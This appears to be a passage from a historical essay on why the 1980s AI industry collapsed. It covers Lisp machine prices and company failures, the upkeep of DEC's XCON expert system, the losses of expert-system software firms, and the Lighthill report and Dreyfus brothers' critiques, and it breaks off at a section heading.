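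The 1988 prices show why. Suppose five programmers write an expert system and 100 customers each need a computer to run it. Assume a Symbolics 3650 costs $50,000, somewhat less than its actual price, and a Sun costs $14,000, not counting the Lisp software.

| Plan | Programmers' computers | Customers' computers | Total per installed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics for everyone | $250,000 | $5,000,000 | $52,500 |
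| Write on Symbolics, run on Sun | $250,000 | $1,400,000 | $16,500 |
| Sun for everyone | $70,000 | $1,400,000 | $14,700 |

For the programmers, the Lisp machine could still be a sensible purchase. It cost $36,000 more than the Sun, or $12,000 a year over three years. At the $75,000 salary that the instructors in Los Angeles quoted, a programmer would have had to produce about 16 percent more to cover the difference. If the instructors' figure of $20,000 to $30,000 for support was annual, the programmer would have had to produce 43 to 56 percent more, still far below the tenfold gain that Noftsker claimed.

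The customers had no such reason to pay more, because they were not writing Lisp, and many already owned a computer that could do the job. Once the finished program could run on an ordinary machine, Symbolics would sell five computers for this project instead of 105, even if all five programmers were happy with theirs.

A market limited to programmers was also easy to fill. The industry analyst Harvey Newquist estimated in 1988 that the world had 7,000 Lisp machines, possibly more than it had experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls the comparison hyperbole, but Phillips also concludes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

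By early 1987, these prices had led several companies that sold toolkits for building expert systems, including Carnegie Group, to start rewriting their products in C, a language that almost any computer could run. Tech Monitor called this a "body blow" to Symbolics, which was then laying off 160 people, 17 percent of its workforce.

### What happened to the four companies

Symbolics' sales of machines and other products fell by 45 percent in two years, while its income from services such as training and consulting doubled.

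| Fiscal year | Products, $ million | Services, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics was profitable in the last quarter of 1985 but lost $18.1 million, including one-time charges, in the quarter that began in the summer of 1986. It lost more than $25 million over fiscal 1987. In the first half of fiscal 1988 it lost another $19.9 million, including $13.5 million for layoffs, unsold stock and other restructuring costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics to Lease Space in Chatsworth to Rockwell*. By January 1988 it had about 730 employees, down from more than 1,000, and was about to cut another tenth of them, Tech Monitor reported. These cuts produced a profit of $415,000 in the quarter that ended on 2 October 1988, but the company never regained its old size and filed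 for bankruptcy in January 1993.

LMI failed first, filing for bankruptcy in April 1987. It had raised $40 million from investors, but its 1984 sales were only $10 million. Texas Instruments had bought a quarter of LMI in 1983 and used LMI's design for the Explorer. Texas Instruments' industrial automation and AI businesses lost money in 1987, according to Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*, and the company dropped the Explorer in early 1991. Xerox moved its AI business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and closed Envos the next year.

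### Forecasts and later explanations

Histories of the industry contain many explanations of this collapse but hardly any forecasts of it. The clearest forecast came at the 1984 conference, where Ohlander predicted a shakeout among makers of AI machines, but he based it on the cost of failed projects and did not mention workstations.

Two investors had expressed doubts even earlier, at an MIT colloquium in 1983. The venture capitalist Frederick Adler called AI "faddish" and asked what needs it would meet. The investment banker William Janeway thought that only some parts of AI deserved money, and that those might be the parts people no longer called AI. Both men's reasons were commercial. Janeway's remark fits the later history, since the mouse, the large screen and automatic memory management became ordinary features of computing. But they weren't discussing Lisp machines in particular,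 and they gave no date.

Some people inside Symbolics probably had doubts. Weinreb recalls that colleagues told anyone who questioned the company's beliefs that they "just didn't get it", though he doesn't say who disagreed, when or on what grounds. Management was planning for growth. In January 1986, about six months before the losses began, Symbolics signed a ten-year lease on 228,000 square feet in Chatsworth, California. A company vice president expected staff there to grow from 235 to 300 within a year of the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chatsworth Firm Signs Lease for $23 Million* (1986).

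Newquist's best-known warnings date from 1988, when he wrote that AI companies would have to serve corporate data-processing departments to survive into the 1990s, and that the price of Lisp machines had made it "inevitable" that users would look elsewhere. His reasons were commercial and his advice was sound, but by then LMI was bankrupt and Symbolics had been losing money for more than a year. With about ten years' hindsight, Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, said that Symbolics had been doomed from its conception because it neglected customers who only wanted to run programs.

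Symbolics's own forecast from this period was partly wrong. In 1988 its spokesman Neil Weste accepted that a personal computer or workstation containing a Lisp processor would satisfy many customers, but he expected people doing the most demanding work to still need full Lisp machines at $50,000. Three years later Withington put the company at about a sixth of its peak size.

A forecaster in 1982 could have worked out much of the problem from public information. Chips were improving at a well-known rate, and a small company could not match the research budgets of the large chip makers. It would have been harder to predict that Lisp compilers for ordinary processors would become good enough, and that Unix, an operating system that ran on many makes of workstation, would attract so much software.

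### Leases, managers, defence money and expert systems

Leases on empty buildings added to Symbolics' losses and left it less time and money to adapt, but they did not cause its sales to fall. The Chatsworth lease cost about $2.3 million a year, or 2 percent of revenue in fiscal 1986. In March 1988 the company expected to save $2.8 million over the next year by subletting space there and in Massachusetts. Its annual product sales had fallen by far more than that.

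By most accounts, Symbolics was poorly managed. Noftsker wanted to develop new high-end hardware, while Brian Sear, whom the board had hired in December 1986, wanted to cut costs and sell software separately. The board removed both in early 1988. But the heavy losses had begun before Sear arrived, so their quarrel cannot have started the decline. Earlier, the company had delivered its 3600 series about a year late and the next generation two years late. In the mid-1980s, its board also cancelled a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished Lisp programs on cheap personal computers. From 1986 to 1988, many potential customers wanted only the software, but Symbolics did not switch completely to selling software until 1993.

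Better managers might have saved Symbolics as a software company, but probably not the market for its machines. Thomas Knight, another founder, told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled even with better management. Texas Instruments and Xerox, which had different managers and other businesses to support them, also gave up Lisp machines. Bad management could also ruin a company that sold the kind of computer that replaced Lisp machines. Weinreb points out that Graylin and colleagues never consider why Apollo, which sold such computers, failed.

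Defence spending is a stronger rival explanation. Graylin and colleagues argue that much of the demand came from researchers working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down missiles from space, and that officials did not insist on value for money. Weinreb disputes the importance of that programme but agrees that DARPA grants ultimately paid for many of the machines. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times listed slower spending by defence firms among the causes of Symbolics' troubles, along with competition from Sun and Apollo. But DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did not stop new spending on AI until that year, after Symbolics had reported six quarterly losses in a row. DARPA's decision therefore came too late to be the original cause, although defence cuts deepened the fall and earlier hesitation by defence contractors may have helped to start it.

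Disappointment with expert systems also reduced demand. Many customers had bought Lisp machines because of the hype around AI and did not know what to do with them. Thomas Martin, who ran Arthur D. Little's AI programme, said in 1988 that people had "vastly underrated" the training they would need. The leading expert system software firms were also losing money at the time. But disappointment was only part of the explanation, because sales of packaged AI grew after 1988 while Symbolics shrank, and much of the work had moved to other machines.

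The case fits the commercial account well because of this movement. Lisp machines ran Lisp quickly and helped programmers write it, as their makers had promised. The main objection was commercial by the perfect-machine test, because even a Lisp machine that never failed would have been an extra computer that could not run most of a company's other software.

The price test is less conclusive. At a tenth of the price, a Symbolics machine would have cost less than a Sun, and more software companies might have built products on it. But Xerox was already selling a Lisp machine for $9,995 in 1985, and it had only 9 percent of the market the next year. In 1988 Symbolics offered a board that turned a Macintosh into a Lisp machine for $10,900, according to Tech Monitor, but this did not restore its sales. The purchase price mattered, but so did the cost of integrating a machine that needed its own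 programmers, software and support. Graham wrote that he switched to a Sun partly for speed and partly because he found Lisp machines needlessly elaborate.

A forecaster could have used a capability argument to predict some of the damage. Someone who believed in 1984 that hand-written rules would never capture what an expert knows could reasonably have expected customers to lose interest in expert systems and the Lisp machines that ran them. But that argument gave no reason to expect customers to keep building expert systems and run them on Suns and personal computers instead.

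## Expert systems and the cost of keeping them in use

A company that moved its expert system from a Lisp machine to a cheaper computer still had to keep the rules up to date. The best record of that work comes from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used R1, John McDermott's program for checking orders, under the name XCON. It became the most publicised expert system of the 1980s.

DEC let customers choose among about 420 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, so most orders were one of a kind. Some orders left out a necessary part, and others combined parts that did not work together. DEC's technical editors had to find these faults and draw diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machines. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed.

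### Three rules and one order

XCON had a set of rules, a list of facts about the current order, and an interpreter. Each rule had the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The interpreter looked for rules whose conditions matched the facts, chose one and carried out its action. The action changed the facts, so different rules might match on the next round. The program stopped when no rule matched.

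John McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes some of the limits on attaching disk and tape drives to a VAX. Three of them, slightly simplified, make a small expert system:

1. If there are more than seven ordinary tape drives for each controlling tape drive, add a part that turns an ordinary drive into a controlling one.
2. If more than eight disk drives and controlling tape drives share a data channel, add another channel with its own adaptor.
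3. If the order has more than three adaptors and no expansion cabinet, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders seven disk drives, one controlling tape drive and nine ordinary ones, with one channel for the drives and two for other equipment.

| Round | Rule that matches | Controlling tape drives | Ordinary tape drives | Drive channels | Adaptors in total | Extra cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
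| Start | None yet | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Rule 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Rule 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Rule 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The customer needs an extra cabinet because the order has two tape drives too many, although no rule mentions both tape drives and cabinets. Because such results came from a chain of rules that the programmer did not have to plan in full, rules were easy to add, but the effects of a change were hard to foresee.

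The example also shows brittleness. If DEC introduced a channel that could take 16 drives, the program would keep adding a second channel at the ninth drive until somebody rewrote rule 2. The program would not warn the user that the rule was out of date.

### XCON's accuracy and savings

In October and November 1979, DEC ran the program on 50 recent orders and had six experts check the results. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that they found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details finer than those the technical editors worked out. People at DEC expected that the program would soon get at least 90 percent of orders right.

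Fifty orders were too few to judge the program by. From May to December 1980, DEC's factories sent in problem reports on about 40 percent of the orders it handled. McDermott divided the causes into five classes of roughly equal size: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, mistakes in typing the order, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. The program and its data were therefore at fault in about 24 percent of orders, and the people entering orders or reporting problems were at fault in another 16 percent.

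One complaint was about how the program handled incomplete orders, not about its accuracy. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the program added the missing parts, as intended. But the factories assembled what they could while somebody asked the customer about the rest, so they could not use diagrams that included the added parts. McDermott and two DEC employees changed the program to configure such orders twice, once with the additions and once without. The change took less than a month of one person's work, but nobody had seen the need for it until the program was in a factory.

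XCON improved. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. DEC had a reason to publicise a large figure, because it sold computers to people who built expert systems. But it also kept enlarging the program for years, which it had no reason to do if the program was losing money.

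### Half the rules every year

XCON grew with DEC's product range. The figures below come from McDermott; *R1 and Beyond* (1984) by Polit, a DEC employee; and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing on real orders |
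| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove repetition |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |

The first 250 rules were enough for simple orders, but covering the special cases took another 500. McDermott had guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed, but it contained a third. The experts noticed that a special case was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake.

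Fixing mistakes one at a time by adding rules left the program tangled. In 1980 McDermott's group rewrote it and removed a third of its rules, but this took four person-months, compared with three for the original prototype. The way the interpreter chose between rules probably made the tangle worse. When two rules matched and one had all the other's conditions plus more, the interpreter used the more specific one. A programmer could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule without changing the old one, but anyone who later changed the old rule had to know about every exception to it.

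Soloway and colleagues reported that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 12 every working day. DEC was developing a new programming language, RIME, and writing a successor to XCON in it, largely to make the rules easier to maintain.

This work needed a permanent staff. McDermott's side had spent less than a year of one person's time getting the program ready for DEC to use. DEC then set up a group of 12 people to look after it: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain the rules and three to fit the program into other departments' work. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC began training its own specialists with a 14-week course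 followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989, according to Haigh, 59 technical staff maintained the company's internal expert systems. That same year, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, by Barker and O'Connor, described how XCON had become one of a group of configuration systems over the past decade.

The break-even formula for a machine that replaces a person spreads a single integration cost over all the tasks the machine will ever do. An expert system also has a yearly maintenance cost. If that cost is *M* and the system does *n* tasks a year, it pays when

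*r* + *e* + *I*/*N* + *M*/*n* < *h*.

At DEC, *M* depended mainly on how often the products changed, and hardly at all on the number of orders. If each of the 59 specialists cost $100,000 a year, including overheads, together they would have cost $5.9 million, or about 15 percent of the savings DEC claimed. A company with equally complicated products but a tenth of the orders would have saved only $4 million. It might have needed almost as many specialists, in which case it would have lost nearly $2 million a year. DEC's savings were therefore a poor guide to what a smaller buyer could expect. DEC's own margin is uncertain, because the 59 people also looked after other systems and the company may already have subtracted their pay from the savings it claimed.

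### What happened to the first commercial systems

DEC was an exceptional user, but Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, studied a wider group. Starting from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, Gill traced an important subset by telephone and collected detailed information on each system. All dated from the early and middle 1980s. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate of loss was constant over the five years, about a fifth of the surviving systems fell out of use each year.

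Gill's analysis suggested that failure to meet technical or economic objectives did not explain why so many systems were short-lived. Four managerial problems seemed to matter most:

- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it;
- the change from developing the system to maintaining it went badly;
- the organisation's priorities shifted.

This finding counts against the view that expert systems failed because they could not do their jobs. It also counts against a simple version of the commercial explanation, since many of the abandoned systems had apparently done what their owners wanted at an acceptable cost. It fits better with the claim that the hard part was integrating a system into an organisation and keeping it in use. The economic objectives may also have been incomplete. A manager who approved a project in 1984 could easily have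 budgeted for building the system but forgotten the staff it would need in 1990. The system would then have met its economic objective but still cost more than the company wanted to pay.

A survey of this kind is good evidence about how long systems lasted because it starts from a list made before anyone knew which would survive. This avoids the error of studying only famous successes or failures. But a 1987 catalogue leaves out systems that had failed by then, and a telephone survey is more likely to miss a system when everyone who worked on it has left. Both gaps would make the survival rate look higher than it was.

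The reasons for abandonment are less certain. People had to explain events that were sometimes several years old, and a developer would rather blame a reorganisation than a bad program. There was also no comparison group of ordinary business software from the same years. Companies often replace ordinary programs after a reorganisation or when the only person who understands them leaves, so some of these abandonments may have had little to do with AI. An abandoned system may also have paid for itself, for example by saving money for three years before the company dropped the product it supported.

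### The four leading software firms

Most companies had no one like McDermott to write their rules, so they bought a toolkit and supplied the knowledge themselves. The four best-known toolkit sellers all had losses in 1987 and 1988 and cut staff. The table is based on Phillips's histories of the firms.

| Firm | Money raised by 1986, $ million | Results around the bust |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp | 29 | Profit of almost $1 million on sales of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year |
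| Teknowledge | 17 | Loss of $10 million on sales of $14 million in 1988 |
| Inference | 15 | From 1988 to 1990, only the consulting unit made a profit |
| Carnegie Group | 11 | No profit in any year up to 1989 |

Teknowledge was spending about $1.70 for every dollar it took in. Around the end of 1988 it merged with American Cimflex, which sold factory computer systems and had financial problems of its own. The combined company kept losing money.

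The firms had expected to sell software to customers who would need only a little training. But the toolkits were too complicated for most corporate computer departments to build a useful system without help. IntelliCorp's engineers, or customers working closely with them, built most of the successful systems that used the company's toolkit. In the second half of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. Custom work brought in 90 percent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986.

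Companies selling expert systems had a problem even when their customers were happy. Investors had paid for software businesses, where another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, but got consulting businesses, where another project needs more consultants.

Phillips also blames the firms' dependence on government contracts, which became harder to win from early 1987. Inference had more private customers and suffered less from this. The loss of government work helps explain why several firms got into trouble at the same time. It is weak evidence of whether the toolkits were worth their price, because an agency can cut a research budget without judging the products it pays for.

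### From Lisp to the mainframe

Three of the four firms had started with toolkits written in Lisp, which made integration harder. An expert system that approved loans or scheduled repairs needed data the company already kept in other programs. Those programs weren't written in Lisp, so either the seller or the customer had to write software to connect the two. Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive, and computer departments disliked supporting another language. Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into regular use.

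Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would switch to C, which annoyed many AI researchers. The switch was sensible but didn't rescue the company. Its toolkit for workstations was incompatible with its cheaper one for personal computers, so a customer who outgrew the small version had to rewrite the rules. Inference moved its toolkit to personal computers, DEC machines and IBM mainframes by 1989. IntelliCorp kept Lisp longest, and its customers stopped buying when it changed direction in 1990.

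Prices also fell sharply. IntelliCorp's toolkit had cost about $60,000 and Teknowledge's small one $12,000. By 1988 Paperback Software was selling VP-Expert for $99. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), a newsletter's annual review, put total sales of VP-Expert at about 60,000 copies, a large portion of them to schools.

Yet the most expensive toolkits grew fastest. The newsletter's estimates for the United States were as follows.

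| Kind of toolkit | Sold in 1988 | Income, $ million | Sold in 1989 | Income, $ million | Income per copy in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 23.5 | 4,500 | 30 | About $6,700 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 11 | 237 | 22 | About $93,000 |

Large companies kept their data on mainframes, and many employees could use a mainframe system at once. Companies bought even the best-selling medium-sized toolkit of 1989, from a firm called Aion, because it matched the mainframe toolkit they had chosen or planned to buy. They would pay 14 times as much for software that fitted their existing computers, so the high price of the early toolkits was probably a smaller obstacle than their poor fit.

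These figures are rough. The editor described the method as "less than scientific" and had promised the sellers anonymity. The previous year's forecasts for 1989 had been too high for every size of toolkit. For medium-sized toolkits, the forecast was 7,000 copies, and the newsletter later counted 4,500. Still, errors of that size would not remove the difference in growth.

The newsletter also counted several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones in use at the start of 1990. It found that users had grown steadily more confident over the three years in which many sellers failed or shrank. Because the newsletter was written for people in the business, it had an interest in reporting this, but the United States government later found that sales of packaged AI doubled between 1988 and 1993, which is consistent with the newsletter's account.

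### Was maintenance only the price of brittleness?

An expert system needed constant maintenance because it could not learn. When DEC introduced a new disk drive, a technical editor could read the manual and work out how the drive affected an order, but XCON needed a programmer to write the rules. On this view, the 59 maintenance staff were doing the part of the job the program could not do, and calling their salaries a commercial problem hides a failure of AI.

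John McDermott's own account supports this. He blamed the tangle in XCON's rules on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Senator lists the inability to learn among the main limitations of expert systems, because the world keeps changing. In 1986, Mike McCown of the Air Force had already linked this limitation to the cost of maintenance.

DEC's division of labour in maintaining XCON is further evidence. XCON kept its descriptions of components in a database, separate from its rules. Staff who added descriptions needed no special training, but those who changed the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. The expensive part of maintenance was changing the rules, which required judgement that XCON lacked about how components affected one another.

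Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, tried to overcome brittleness by writing more rules. Cyc was meant to hold enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that the first stage would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh writes that building a single consistent store of knowledge proved impossible. More money for maintenance would evidently not have solved this problem.

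The objection is right about where much of the cost came from, but it doesn't explain as well which systems companies kept. XCON could not learn either, yet DEC expanded it for a decade. American Express had Inference build Authorizer's Assistant to help staff decide whether to approve credit card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months. Phillips reports that the savings in staff time alone gave American Express a return of 45 to 67 percent a year on its investment. A third of Gill's systems thrived, and these were also early, rule-based systems from the same years as those that disappeared. None of these systems could learn, so the difference must lie in how much each system saved, how often its subject changed, and whether the owner could keep people to maintain it.

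Companies could also work around brittleness. DEC had people in its factories check XCON's diagrams before technicians used them, and their problem reports led to about 100 new rules in the second half of 1980. The experts who tested XCON in 1979 thought that even with its gaps it would probably do better than the human editors, because people's attention wandered. Bobrow and colleagues advised in 1986 that one simple style of building expert systems suited subjects that required little knowledge, and where that knowledge rarely changed. A buyer who followed that advice could have avoided much of the maintenance without any advance in AI.

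Gill's four reasons can be sorted by whether each would have disappeared if the program could have kept its own rules up to date.

| Reason for abandonment | Gone if the program could update itself? |
|---|---|
| Users did not accept the system | Probably not |
| The company could not keep its developers | Mostly |
| The change from development to maintenance went badly | Mostly |
| The organisation's priorities shifted | No |

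Two of the four reasons therefore stem from what the programs could not do. Because the programs could not learn, every buyer bore a cost, but a forecaster would also have had to compare that cost with each buyer's savings to predict who would stop paying.

Haigh's explanation of the bust is closer to the commercial one. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, but the market for expert system software collapsed because, in Haigh's view, most companies struggled to build up the skills to use it. They had bought the software to automate expertise but had to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

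The comparison with databases rules out some other explanations, since databases succeeded despite their academic founders, new ideas and unfamiliar software. But it doesn't separate cost from capability as cleanly as Haigh's account suggests. Databases needed fewer specialists partly because their task was easier. A database only has to store what people enter and find it again. When a company launches a product, a clerk adds a record and the database software stays the same. An expert system has to draw conclusions about the new product, and somebody may have to change its rules.

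Companies kept using rules after the sellers failed. Senator describes how Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their own products, where it could work directly on a company's records. Programs that configure complicated products also remained in use. Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, in *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, trace them from XCON to programs built around a model of the product, then to mainstream business software and toolkits that let customers design their own versions.

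## Lighthill and the Dreyfus brothers on what machines could not do

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the most ambitious part of AI was failing, and British support for the field soon declined. In 1984 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research, wrote that no program built from experts' rules would ever surpass those experts. Within a few years the companies selling tools for such programs were struggling. Both warnings were mainly about capability and came before a downturn, which makes them the best historical evidence against the view that accurate forecasts of AI busts rested on commercial reasons.

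### Lighthill's three categories

The council was the main funder of British university science, and it was receiving more and more applications to fund work on AI. Its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey early in 1973, with replies from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

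Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- Category C used computer models to study the brain and nervous system.
- Category B, which he called "building robots", was meant as a bridge between A and C. Its programs imitated human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table of toy blocks, without doing any useful work.

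Lighthill found some respectable achievements in A and C, though fewer than researchers had hoped. He thought B was failing, and that without it AI was not a single field.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by search tries sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. If it has *n* choices at each step and needs *r* steps, there are *n*ʳ sequences to try. The table is for a computer that checks a million sequences a second. The last two columns show the effect of a heuristic, a rule of thumb that picks out the three most promising of ten choices.

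| Steps | Sequences, 10 choices | Time | Sequences, 3 choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 729 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 11.6 days | 531,441 | Half a second |
| 18 | 1 million trillion | 32,000 years | 387 million | 6.5 minutes |
| 24 | 1 trillion trillion | 32 billion years | 282 billion | 3.3 days |

Faster computers help very little. With ten choices at each step, a machine a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further in the same time. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed, and Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when their makers put in a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

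Lighthill applied the same argument to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, the most admired program of the day, which could hold a typed conversation about toy blocks on a table. He praised it, but pointed out that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to keep the program from being extended much further. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the famous dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program was never robust, even with blocks.

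### McCarthy's reply

In his 1974 reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic by definition reduces it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had made the same point in the council's volume, adding that nobody could yet know how much heuristics would reduce it.

They were right that the explosion was already well known, but this does not refute Lighthill's argument, because a heuristic only delays the explosion. At 36 steps, even the program with three choices would need about 4,800 years. Computer scientists later found that many of AI's central problems belong to a class for which no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

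McCarthy mainly objected that the three categories left out AI's own subject, how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a brain or a machine. Lighthill had written, for example, that a chess program's skill lay in the formula it used to score positions, but experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. Researchers learned this by building chess programs, work that served neither industry nor brain science.

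The two men also disagreed about the right comparison for category A. Lighthill wanted to judge automation against ordinary engineering, and cited a British automatic landing system that used no AI. Its makers had satisfied the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would require AI. His answer was sound on capability, but an airline that flies only between equipped airports has no reason to pay for that ability, so Lighthill's comparison was the better guide to what customers would buy. INPUT made a similar comparison in its 1985 warning about expert systems.

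McCarthy conceded that AI had so far been "only moderately successful". He complained that many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked. He also regretted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had wrongly predicted what computers would achieve and by when.

### A limit with a date

Lighthill claimed a near-term limit on what AI could do. He thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge "to be developed in the 20th century", and he refused to speculate about anything later. He came closest to claiming a permanent capability ceiling when he wrote only that clever software may never reproduce the brain's power to organise itself.

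The claim about 2000 was correct, since no such system existed then. The large language models that now fit the description arrived about twenty years later. Lighthill's claims about single tasks were less accurate. He said that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also thought the outlook was poor for machine translation versatile enough to be commercially valuable, but four years later the European Commission acquired Systran.

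Lighthill also expected the successful parts of A and C to grow closer, over the next 25 years, to the industries and sciences that used them. B might lose prestige if it kept failing, and funding would eventually fall. AI would then break up as a field.

Lighthill's account gave a fairly good idea of which work would survive. The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s were specialised programs full of knowledge about one subject, as Dendral had been. But since all of them were specialised, his account did not distinguish the ones companies kept from the ones they abandoned. It was also consistent with a recovery. After a review in September 1982, the British council returned to AI through "knowledge-based systems", the kind of work Lighthill had thought most promising.

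### Britain's bust and America's growth

According to a later introduction to the survey by Lighthill and colleagues, it provoked a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost ten years. Lighthill was advising the body that controlled the money, as the ALPAC committee had done, so this may not be the successful forecast from capability that it appears to be. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing support from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If so, the council had decided against the laboratory before Lighthill supplied his reasons. Lighthill had also expected funding to decline slowly as failures accumulated, but confidence collapsed at once and returned within a decade.

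Haigh finds it unclear whether the survey also set off an American AI winter from 1974 to 1980, which is the usual account in popular histories. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. That change would have hurt the big AI laboratories whatever Lighthill had written.

Haigh argues more broadly that AI research as a whole kept growing. His evidence includes the rapid growth of the American computing society's AI group. By 1978, one in eleven of the society's members belonged to the group, while the society as a whole had grown by less than half since 1969. Almost 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print.

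These figures are good evidence that interest did not fall, and so that the 1970s had no AI winter in the full sense. They are much weaker evidence about funding, because joining a society costs little and Haigh gives no totals for research grants.

Haigh also explains that one report could do so much harm because AI had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential and so depended on a handful of government sponsors. A sponsor that funds research in the hope of general intelligence has good reason to stop when somebody shows that the goal is remote, but a manufacturer that already saves money with a narrow program has much less reason to care. Capability arguments may therefore be a better guide to cuts in research funding than to falls in sales.

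### Five stages of skill

The Dreyfus brothers wrote about products that companies were already buying. They made their forecast in November 1984 in a magazine article, *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984), and developed it in the book *Mind Over Machine* (Dreyfus, 1986). Their argument starts from how people acquire a skill. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a version of the argument from about 1997, is the source of the examples below.

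| Stage | What the person does | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules to features that anyone can recognise | Changes to second gear at 10 miles an hour | Exchanges pieces when the values favour it |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses signs learned from examples | Changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan to decide what matters | Weighs speed and road surface on an exit ramp, then decides whether to brake | Decides to attack the king and ignores other weaknesses |
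| Proficient | Sees what needs doing, then works out how | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides how hard to brake | Sees that an attack is right, then calculates the moves |
| Expert | Sees what to do and does it | Slows down without thinking | Sees the best move at once |

On this account, people rely on rules in the early stages of learning a skill. An expert has stored the outcomes of tens of thousands of situations and recognises which ones the current situation resembles. When an interviewer asks for rules, the expert has to go back to the ones beginners learn. A program that applies those rules can beat a beginner because it is faster and has a perfect memory, but it will be competent at best.

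Stuart Dreyfus tested part of this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan added up numbers read out about once a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own, although the adding left him no attention for working out moves. The result is striking, but it comes from one player, and most of the other evidence for the five stages comes from people's descriptions of their own experience. The psychologist Fernand Gobet has criticised the model for ignoring relevant research, and Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) call his reading of the model highly selective.

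Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, thought instead that experts still followed rules but no longer noticed them, like people tying their shoes. Kaplan's games cannot settle which explanation is right, because unconscious rules might also work quickly. The difference hardly matters to someone building an expert system, since the expert cannot state the rules in either case.

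### What the brothers predicted

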